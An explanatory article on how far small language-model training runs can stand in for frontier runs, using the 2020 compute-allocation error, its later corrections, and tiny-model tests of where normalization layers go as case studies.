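# Whether small experiments can recover what AI labs learn from their largest training runs

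## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by processing a very large collection of it. It can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A company makes such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model a little at a time. A frontier run is one that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Few organizations can pay for one, and those that can publish little of what they learn. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the basic curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text and remarked that labs rarely share even this. Labs withhold some of what they learn deliberately. Before METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, released its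 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

How much of this knowledge could outsiders recover by running their own experiments, thousands or millions of times smaller? The answer affects how long a lead built on secrecy can last and what a university group can find out for itself. The companies also depend on small experiments. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, their data teams routinely train proxy models, which are small models used only to help decide something about a large one. Nobody disputes that small runs are useful, but people disagree about how small they can be and which questions they can answer.

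### What happens in a training run

A model contains parameters, numbers that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. Engineers split the training text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

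Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the usual definition:

L = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 10, as if the model were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and a lower value of either measure means better predictions.

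Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Kaplan explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Because pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, two products built on the same pretrained model can have the same pretraining loss but differ a great deal in ability.

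Engineers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training starts. For example, the learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the batch size controls how much text goes into each adjustment. A good method with a bad learning rate can easily lose to a worse method whose learning rate is well chosen. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that such poor tuning accounts for much of the bad reputation of very small runs.

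### Compute and scaling laws

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For the standard kind of language model, a good approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is bookkeeping. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the program works out the adjustment.

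A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from their own runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of size or data removes, because most sentences could continue in several reasonable ways and so text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the matching penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

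The exponents are small, so progress is slow. If a were 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters would cut the size penalty by about 19 percent, and halving the penalty would take a model ten times as large.

For a fixed compute budget C, one split between model size and training data gives the lowest loss. Minimizing the loss with 6ND = C gives a model size N that grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and a token count D that grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Both penalties then fall in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b were both 0.3, that exponent would be −0.15, and ten times the compute would remove about 29 percent of the reducible loss (everything above E).

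The constants may be unreliable. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the law and the conclusions researchers draw from it. A trend can also bend, and Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* cites 2022 work in which Caballero and colleagues found that such breaks are hard to predict from smaller-scale data.

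### How wide the cost gap is

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend close to 20 billion training tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. By the formula, training that model on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a fairly serious experiment outside the large companies. The models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), an open study that released all of its models and code, took between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP each.

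A reasonable round figure for a frontier run is 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than that, including reinforcement learning. Regulators have set thresholds of similar size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists one of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and one of 10^26 in an American framework of that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 830,000 times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter model.

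Many of the experiments in dispute are much smaller still. A model with 34 million parameters, at the same 20 tokens per parameter, needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 700 million times less than the frontier run. Compute falls this fast because tokens shrink along with parameters, so compute is proportional to the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues, whose own models range from 4 million to 268 million parameters, calculate that a single run with 1 billion parameters would take as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. The main attraction of working at tiny sizes is that a group with enough compute for only one run with a billion parameters can instead try a thousand configurations and see how much the results vary.

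"Small" means something different inside a large company. A test at one percent of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^24 FLOP, enough for more than 8,000 of the 1-billion-parameter runs. When a company's researchers report that small experiments guide their decisions, they may mean experiments of that size, and an outsider with a few graphics cards could learn rather little from their success.

### Forecasts, rankings and know-how

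People who discuss "what labs learn" from large runs tend to treat several kinds of lesson as one, though the evidence for each is different.

One kind is a forecast of the loss or ability that a run of a given size will reach. Scaling laws are meant to forecast the loss, which is difficult when the run is far larger than those used to fit the law. With both exponents at the illustrative 0.3, the reducible loss of a 10^26 FLOP run would be only about an eighth of that in the 1-billion-parameter run, so E would make up most of the loss to be forecast. Small runs give poor estimates of E. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of small runs, the fits agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. Ability is even harder to forecast. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but the link to particular tasks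 is loose. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale.

To rank two methods, researchers need to know only which will be better in a large model, not the exact loss of either. An error that affects both methods equally does not change the order. The danger is a rank reversal, where method A beats method B in small models but loses to it in large ones. Under the formula, a small difference in exponents can cause this. Suppose that B's reducible loss is 5 percent higher than A's in a small run, but falls as compute to the power −0.16, while A's falls as compute to the power −0.15. B catches up at about 130 times the compute, and at 830,000 times, its reducible loss is about 8 percent lower than A's. These numbers are invented, but differences in exponent of this size are plausible and hard to measure. Researchers usually guard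 against rank reversals with a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size, to see whether an advantage holds, grows or fades as the runs get larger.

Labs also gain practical know-how, meaning how to keep a large run working. Thousands of chips have to exchange data without errors, numbers inside the network must not grow until training collapses, and somebody has to notice when a run has gone subtly wrong. No scaling law covers these problems, and they may never occur in a small run on one machine.

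### Recovering a known answer is easier than finding a new one

Much of the evidence that small runs suffice comes from researchers who take a question the field has already settled, run small experiments, and get the accepted answer. This shows that the small runs contained the information and that someone could have extracted it.

Reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than discovering it. Earlier work has already narrowed the options to two or three worth testing, where the original researchers faced hundreds. People who know the answer also tend to check the code and keep tuning until they get it, then stop looking for mistakes and write it up. When the data allow two readings, they know which to prefer.

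That last problem came up when Lourie and colleagues used small models to ask where in a network to put the layers that keep its signals in a steady numerical range. When they let each of two designs have its own irreducible loss, the design the field has abandoned appeared to win at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed one irreducible loss for both, the accepted design stayed ahead. They favored the accepted design, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because it scaled better over the sizes they had measured. Those reasons are sensible, but a team working before the question was settled would have had the same two interpretations and might have needed a much larger run to be sure.

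The stronger test is to choose a method using only small runs, announce the choice, and then check whether the method beats the alternatives in a large run. Outsiders can do the first two steps but usually cannot pay for the third, so most of the cases that could answer the question involve a company with a large budget.

### What people disagree about

The strong claim is that small runs are enough if researchers do them well. Lourie and colleagues come close to making it. In their view, scaling laws hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters, and earlier researchers missed them because they did not tune thoroughly enough. They limit the claim to research that changes the model and keeps the training data fixed. With the data fixed, models of equal loss have about equal abilities, so a researcher can improve abilities by lowering loss. With different data, a lower loss may not mean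 a better model. Companies put a great deal of work into their data, so this limit excludes much of what outsiders would want to know. Lourie and colleagues also warn against choosing between models simply by extending their fitted curves.

The opposing view is that some lessons appear only at large scale. Perhaps the clearest account of why that might be so comes from Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, a company that develops open models. Millidge took part in the discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Millidge argues that making a model bigger improves it only when several conditions hold at once. The training objective must keep rewarding the model for learning more about the data, with no shortcut that satisfies the objective early; predicting the next token does this well. The data must contain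 almost endless structure that a model can still learn. The network's design must be able to express that structure and stay numerically stable as the network grows. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, must keep lowering the loss without breaking down. The engineers also need computing systems that can handle the training run, along with ways to choose hyperparameters and catch instabilities. Millidge thinks that research has largely dealt with the first four conditions and that the systems are now often the hardest part.

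Each condition becomes harder to meet as models grow, so meeting it at a small size does not guarantee meeting it at a large one. Millidge's best example is a programming error that leaks a trace of the next token into the model's input. A small model lacks the capacity to learn to use the leak, so its results look normal. A large model does learn to use it, and training collapses for no obvious reason. Millidge offers this as a practitioner's judgment, with no experiments to show how often such failures happen. The argument concerns know-how and design more than forecasts of loss.

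If the strong claim is right, repeating a misleading small experiment at the same size with more care should give the right answer. If the denial is right, some of these experiments will stay misleading no matter how carefully someone repeats them, because the effect is absent from small models or too faint to detect there.

The middle position is that the answer depends on the kind of lesson. A ranking of two network designs might carry over from tiny models, while the know-how for running ten thousand chips does not. This seems the most natural position, but it is also the easiest to hold whatever the evidence shows. It is useful only if its supporters can predict which lessons will transfer.

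## Model size against training data: the 2020 error and its correction

In 2020, small training runs led AI companies to the wrong answer about how to split additional compute between a larger model and more training text. That answer influenced some of the largest models of the next two years. Other researchers later used small runs to work out what had gone wrong.

### The 2020 rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and the first author is the Kaplan now at Anthropic. They gave most models the same schedule of 250,000 steps, with about 524,000 tokens in each step. For each amount of compute, they looked up which model had the lowest loss at that point and plotted its size. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to a straight line. After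 a correction for batch size, they concluded that

N grows as C^0.73 and D grows as C^0.27

where N is again parameters, D training tokens and C compute. With ten times the compute, a company should train a model with 5.4 times the parameters on only 1.9 times the text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that its rule for dividing compute between model size and training data had to fail somewhere. At a large enough size, its formulas predicted a lower loss than the amount of training text could support. The paper put that point at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. By 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a single model, Gopher.

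According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind listed the largest models of the time, and their figures show how little text each received for its size. The last row is the model they trained in response.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
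|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### The Chinchilla test

Hoffmann and colleagues used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. First, they trained each of several model sizes for four different durations and picked the best model at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted their formula for loss to all the results. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and text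 should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. With a thousand times the compute, the 2020 rule gives about 155 times the parameters, while an exponent of 0.50 gives about 32 times.

These methods estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

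The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team had also switched to a better optimizer, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and slightly changed the mix of text. They had only two runs at this size and none at intermediate sizes. However, they ran a better-controlled test at 10^21 FLOP, nearly 600 times less compute. It compared a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size given by the 2020 rule, with a 2.80-billion-parameter model, close to the size given by their own. Both models used the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

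Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 error to the learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. The 2020 team had spread this decay over about 130 billion tokens but measured losses much earlier in the run, when the rate was still high. This made short training look less effective than it could have been. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not shown that fixing the decay would change the exponent.

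### Leaving out the embedding parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the error to a simpler cause, which was that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out when they counted parameters. This table stores a list of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary. They excluded it because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in a very small one the table can hold most of the parameters.

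Pearce and Song showed the effect in four steps:

1. They fitted a relation between the two ways of counting. If N is the count without the table, the total is about N + 47,491 × N^(1/3). For a model with 1 million other parameters, the table makes up 83 percent of the total. For one with 70 billion, it makes up about 0.3 percent.
2. They put this relation into the loss formula from the Chinchilla work, so that the formula used the 2020 team's way of counting both parameters and compute.
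3. They solved for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The result was no longer a power law. With one set of constants, the exponent is about 0.76 for the tiniest models, rises somewhat at around 10 million parameters, then falls to 0.51 for large ones.
4. They simulated 20 models over the size range of the 2020 study and fitted a single power law to them, as that team had done. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used for the loss formula.

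Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count raises the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, because the table grows more slowly than the rest of the model. When the rest grows tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million parameters, the total grows only about 3.5 times. Without the table, the best model size therefore appears to rise more steeply with compute.

This derivation starts from the Chinchilla law, so it cannot confirm that law independently. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, and 0.74 from the same runs when they left out the embedding table. The largest run took about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, about 40 million times less than Chinchilla. Getting the right exponent at that size is remarkable, though the models spanned less than a sixfold range of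 sizes and used a context of only 16 tokens. The result also depended on tuning, since using one learning rate for all five models gave an exponent of 0.58.

### Warmup and tuning

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 procedure and then corrected it in stages. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text.

| Procedure | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
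|---|---|---|
| 2020 procedure reproduced | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row matches the 0.88 that the 2020 team found before their batch-size correction. The second row concerns the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer is as large as the embedding table, and the 2020 team left it out of their compute estimates too. The omission understated compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models in the reproduction and roughly 90 percent for the smallest.

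Warmup is the opening part of a run, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The 2020 team warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Under the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would end long before the warmup did. To get past the warmup, small models had to train on far more text than they should have needed. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so as runs got larger, the data needed seemed to grow slowly and the model size quickly.

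The batch size caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They also had to change a setting that controls how far back the optimizer averages over past steps, because the usual value worked badly with small batches. Outsiders copying a published recipe could easily miss such a detail.

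Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference to the exponent. Decay did lower the loss, but the last row of the table comes from runs without it. Those runs also provided readings from partway through training, which casts doubt on a related explanation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes the 2020 error to extrapolating from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs.

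The two reconciliations agree on the answer but weigh the causes of the error differently. Pearce and Song treat counting as the main cause, while Porian and colleagues also attribute large shares to warmup and tuning. Each cause's share also depends on the order in which the faults are corrected. All of these faults distort results for small models more than for large ones, so they changed the slope of the fitted line, whereas an error of the same proportion at every size would only have shifted it. They were so damaging because the wrong slope was then extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

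### Errors in the correction

The Chinchilla work also had a fault. Its third method, the fitted formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team had used. Without training any models, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 runs by measuring the position and color of each point on a chart in the published paper. Their fit to this data gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

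They found two causes. The paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The team confirmed this. The early stop also explained an implausibly narrow margin of error, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

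The corrected formula also allows a rough estimate of how much compute the 2020 rule wasted. By its constants, a company could have reached Gopher's pretraining loss with about half of Gopher's compute by dividing it well between model size and training data. The formula's predictions are much less certain for larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that at 10^26 FLOP, the data are consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to models of about 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters.

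The second Chinchilla method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the lowest point, also has problems. Under the loss formula, the true curve is usually lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point can miss the true minimum, depending on which model sizes the researchers tried. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* reports that the method gave biased extrapolations even in simulations without random noise. Outsiders often cannot check for such problems because most of the more than 50 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed left out details needed to reproduce their results.

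The best ratio may also depend on the text. DeepSeek found a higher exponent, 0.58, on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the data. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of it more than once. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers often train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run.

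### Could small runs alone have exposed the fault?

Small runs could have given roughly the right answer in 2020. Porian and colleagues' final experiment on RefinedWeb, including the tuning, took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/1,600 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. They used it to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget, and the result was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size. The original results also showed signs of trouble. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of the 2020 charts, the best training length for many compute budgets was close to the warmup period or even shorter.

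It is less clear that anyone would have looked for the errors, because the wrong line fitted the data as well as the right one. In the reproduction on RefinedWeb, the standard measure of fit was 0.999 with all the errors in place and 0.997 after the corrections. Checking the forecast of loss would not have helped much either. Two of the errors nearly canceled in that forecast, so the curves of loss against compute before and after the corrections almost overlap.

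Both 2024 teams also knew what answer to expect. After Porian and colleagues had fixed the counting and the warmup, their exponent was 0.60, which would mean that ten times the compute calls for four times the parameters and 2.5 times the text. A team unaware of Chinchilla might have published that figure. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. They acknowledge that this could have favored the expected result, though their checks suggest that the effect was small.

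The test at 10^21 FLOP was a more likely way to find the fault. It required only two models, one of the size the rule recommended and one smaller, and researchers could run it without knowing what was wrong with the rule. Training both models took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than the 3 × 10^21 that Porian and colleagues used for their whole project. So researchers probably would have found the fault without a run as large as Chinchilla, although perhaps later, and more likely through medium-sized runs than tiny ones.

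Chinchilla's success showed that the 2020 rule was wrong, but the Chinchilla paper's explanation for the error mostly failed when Porian and colleagues tested it. The faults that did cause the error nearly vanish in large models, so small runs were the best place to find them.

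## Where to put normalization layers: a known answer recovered with tiny models

Bad tuning of small models was one cause of the 2020 error. Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, argue that it also explains why small experiments have so often disappointed researchers since then. They first measured how much tuning very small models need before their losses follow a scaling law. They then turned to where in a network to put the normalization layers, a design question that had taken the field about three years to settle.

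### How much tuning small models need

The team trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on filtered web text. At each size they ran a random search, training many versions of the model with seven hyperparameters picked at random from wide ranges. These included batch size, warmup length and learning rate (0.00001 to 0.1). They tried more than 800 configurations at each size up to 34 million parameters, and 64 at 268 million. The smallest models each took less than an hour to train on a single chip. The team fitted a scaling law to the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters, then checked it on the larger ones.

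Whether a law appeared at all depended on the number of configurations. With 4 per size, there was no visible law. With 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law was clearly visible but gave weak forecasts for larger models, and only with 256 was it accurate. Using all their runs, the team predicted the best losses at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. (Bits per character is pretraining loss averaged over characters instead of tokens, so it does not depend on how a model splits up text.)

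Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98 percent, but a rough law was visible without it. The team also counted parameters in six different ways, and each gave a reasonable law. Counting made a large difference in the dispute over the 2020 rule, but that dispute was about how to divide compute between model size and text. It is easier to show that losses fall along a smooth curve.

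Small models need so much tuning because few configurations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries ten random configurations therefore has about a 56 percent chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 96 percent chance at the larger. Poor tuning can only raise the measured loss, and it tends to do so most in the smallest models, so it changes the slope of the fitted curve as well as adding noise.

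Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many hyperparameters effectively matter. Near the best configuration, the loss rises steeply when some combinations of settings change and hardly at all when others do. The number of steep directions is the effective number of hyperparameters, and it fell toward one as models grew. If chance differences between runs are ignored, the gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to

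M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. To match the precision of 100 runs with γ = 2, a researcher needs about 14 runs if γ is 1 and nearly 900 if γ is 3.

This suggests that researchers could search thoroughly at small sizes, where runs take less compute, and adjust only a little at large ones. The evidence that small adjustments are enough at large sizes is weaker. The team measured sensitivity only up to 268 million parameters, and none of the formulas they tried for how hyperparameters affect loss across sizes worked consistently. For now they tune each size separately.

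### Pre-norm and post-norm

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two sublayers. One, called attention, combines information from different positions in the text, and the other processes each position separately. The network adds each sublayer's output to that sublayer's input, so the sublayer adjusts its input instead of replacing it.

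After many such additions the numbers in the signal can become very large or uneven. Layer normalization brings them back to a standard range. For a list of numbers v, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, give the formula

LN(v) = g × (v − m)/s + b

where m is the mean of the numbers, s is their standard deviation, and g and b are parameters that the model learns. If x is the input to a sublayer and F is the sublayer's calculation, the two designs are:

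- Post-norm: output = LN(x + F(x))
- Pre-norm: output = x + F(LN(x))

The difference matters most during training. To work out how to adjust each parameter, the training program sends a signal, the gradient, backward from the output through all the layers. In pre-norm, the gradient has a direct path back because x passes through the addition unchanged. In post-norm, it has to pass through every normalization step. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, estimate that each step initially shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 1.4. After 8 sublayers it would be 16 times smaller, and after 48 about 17 million times smaller. A shallow model might still train well, but a deep one might not train at all.

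The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, and Baevski and Auli switched to pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable. The evidence was mixed at first. In *Transformers without Tears* (2019), Nguyen and Salazar found pre-norm better in most of their tests. But on a large English-to-German translation task, post-norm did better, scoring 27.58 against pre-norm's 26.83 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

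In 2020, Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which makes a high learning rate dangerous. Warmup avoids the problem. On a German-to-English task, their post-norm model scored about 34 with a warmup of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. With 500 warmup steps it scored 31.16, but the score fell to 2.77 when they doubled the peak learning rate. Pre-norm models trained well without warmup.

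Because post-norm is so sensitive, a comparison that used only a few settings could easily have favored either design. Lourie and colleagues add that pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, which cost more to test. In their view, the 2020 analysis settled the matter, and pre-norm became the standard choice for large language models.

### The experiment with tiny models

The team trained both designs at three sizes to see whether small runs could have given the same answer. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them against the largest.

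| Parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Runs for the cost of one 1-billion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | 65,536 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 64 |

The last column uses the earlier rule that compute grows with the square of model size. By this rule, all the runs together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, or roughly 10^21 FLOP, which is about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run. This total excludes the extra training the team did to lower the learning rate from several points in each run. The 256 largest models used about 86 percent of the total, and the 639 smallest used about 0.2 percent.

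Post-norm got more runs at the two smaller sizes because it was harder to tune. The search also varied the number of layers from 2 to 48, so some of the small models were deep, which was important for a question about depth. The smallest models still provide only limited evidence. In the team's standard 4-million-parameter design, which has two layers, the output layer holds about 93 percent of the parameters, leaving very little of the network for the placement of normalization to affect.

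Before comparing the designs, the team made four checks:

1. **Was the tuning thorough enough?** Close to the optimum, the losses from a random search should follow a particular statistical distribution. Both designs showed it, but at 134 million parameters the team could fit it to the best half of the final pre-norm results and only the best tenth of the post-norm results. At 4 million the shares were almost the same, 8 and 7 percent.
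2. **Does tuning get easier with size?** For pre-norm it clearly did. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs continued to cluster around a worse loss.
3. **Does loss still indicate ability?** On several multiple-choice tests, models with the same loss had similar scores whichever design they used.
4. **Do the scaling laws hold at the largest size?** The law for pre-norm predicted the losses at 134 million parameters very well. The one for post-norm did reasonably well, and the team thought more tuning would improve it.

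Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested and was easier to tune. Ease of tuning is an advantage in itself, because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it.

The third check works only because both designs were trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues call this restriction to fixed data perhaps the most important limitation of small experiments.

### What the fitted curves could not settle

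The curves were less conclusive about much larger models. They predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The check at 134 million parameters could not show which assumption was right, because both versions predicted the losses about equally well.

If irreducible loss reflects only how unpredictable text is, it should be the same for any design that can keep improving with size. But a real design may stop improving earlier. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that better architectures change only the irreducible loss. If that holds here, it is wrong to assume a shared value. The authors' reply to this objection is their warning against choosing a design from the far end of a fitted curve.

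The team's error analysis shows why this caution is necessary. Suppose the irreducible loss is known and a researcher fits a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to results at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. By the team's formula, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss of the 34-million-parameter model becomes an error of about 2 percent at a billion parameters and 5 percent at a trillion. That could easily reverse the ranking of two good designs. In practice the irreducible loss is unknown, which makes the forecast worse.

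They propose to reduce the error by dividing the compute budget more carefully among model sizes. In their worked example, the smallest models get the most runs, but most of the compute goes to a few runs at the largest size, where errors affect the forecast most. They have not yet tried this. Even their most successful forecast, for a model with 268 million parameters, covered only a 64-fold increase in compute over the largest models used in the fit. A frontier run would take about 7 million times as much compute as that 268-million-parameter model.

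The authors also knew the answer in advance, which may have influenced how they read the results. When the post-norm law fitted less well, they attributed this to tuning difficulty, which earlier papers had led them to expect. But they gave the extra runs to post-norm, which should have helped the design they expected to lose. A team that did not know the answer would have seen the same lead for pre-norm and the same tuning trouble, and probably would have chosen pre-norm too, though with less confidence about much larger models.

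### A survey that reached a more pessimistic conclusion

In their survey of scaling laws, Li and colleagues also trained their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they refitted the law using only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of training tokens to parameters changed greatly. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that researchers consider laws from such small models unreliable, and blame poor tuning.

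That explanation is plausible for part of the problem. The survey team held the batch size and most other settings fixed and trained most of their models at three learning rates. To their surprise, choosing the best rate for each model gave a less stable fit than using one rate throughout. They suspected that the true best rate often lay between the values they had tried, so that each model fell short of its optimum by a different amount, but they were unable to test this. The later study describes much the same problem, but Li and colleagues advise researchers to fix the learning rate or set it by a formula, whereas Lourie and colleagues advise them to search through hundreds of configurations.

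The numbers of configurations are hard to compare directly. Many of the runs in a random search over seven settings test combinations that have no chance of working well. A researcher who starts from sensible values may therefore need far fewer than 256, though someone working with an unfamiliar design would not have that advantage.

Better tuning also leaves some of the survey's objections unanswered, such as the law's dependence on the choice of equation. Even the starting values that the team gave the fitting program changed the recommended ratio. The survey also looked at the best balance between model size and amount of training text, while Lourie and colleagues report accuracy for forecasts of loss. In the reproduction of the 2020 work, errors that badly distorted this balance almost canceled out in the forecast. So a law can predict loss well and still be wrong about how large a model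 to train. The survey found no agreement among researchers on how far beyond the data a scaling law can be trusted, and only 13 of its 51 papers had trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

### Tests in larger models

Experiments with larger and deeper models support choosing pre-norm over the original post-norm. *SpanNorm* (2026) trained a 128-layer network with 6.5 billion parameters, and post-norm failed early in the run. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap was already large in smaller models. After tuning the learning rate, it reported a perplexity of 24.8 for post-norm and 20.2 for pre-norm.

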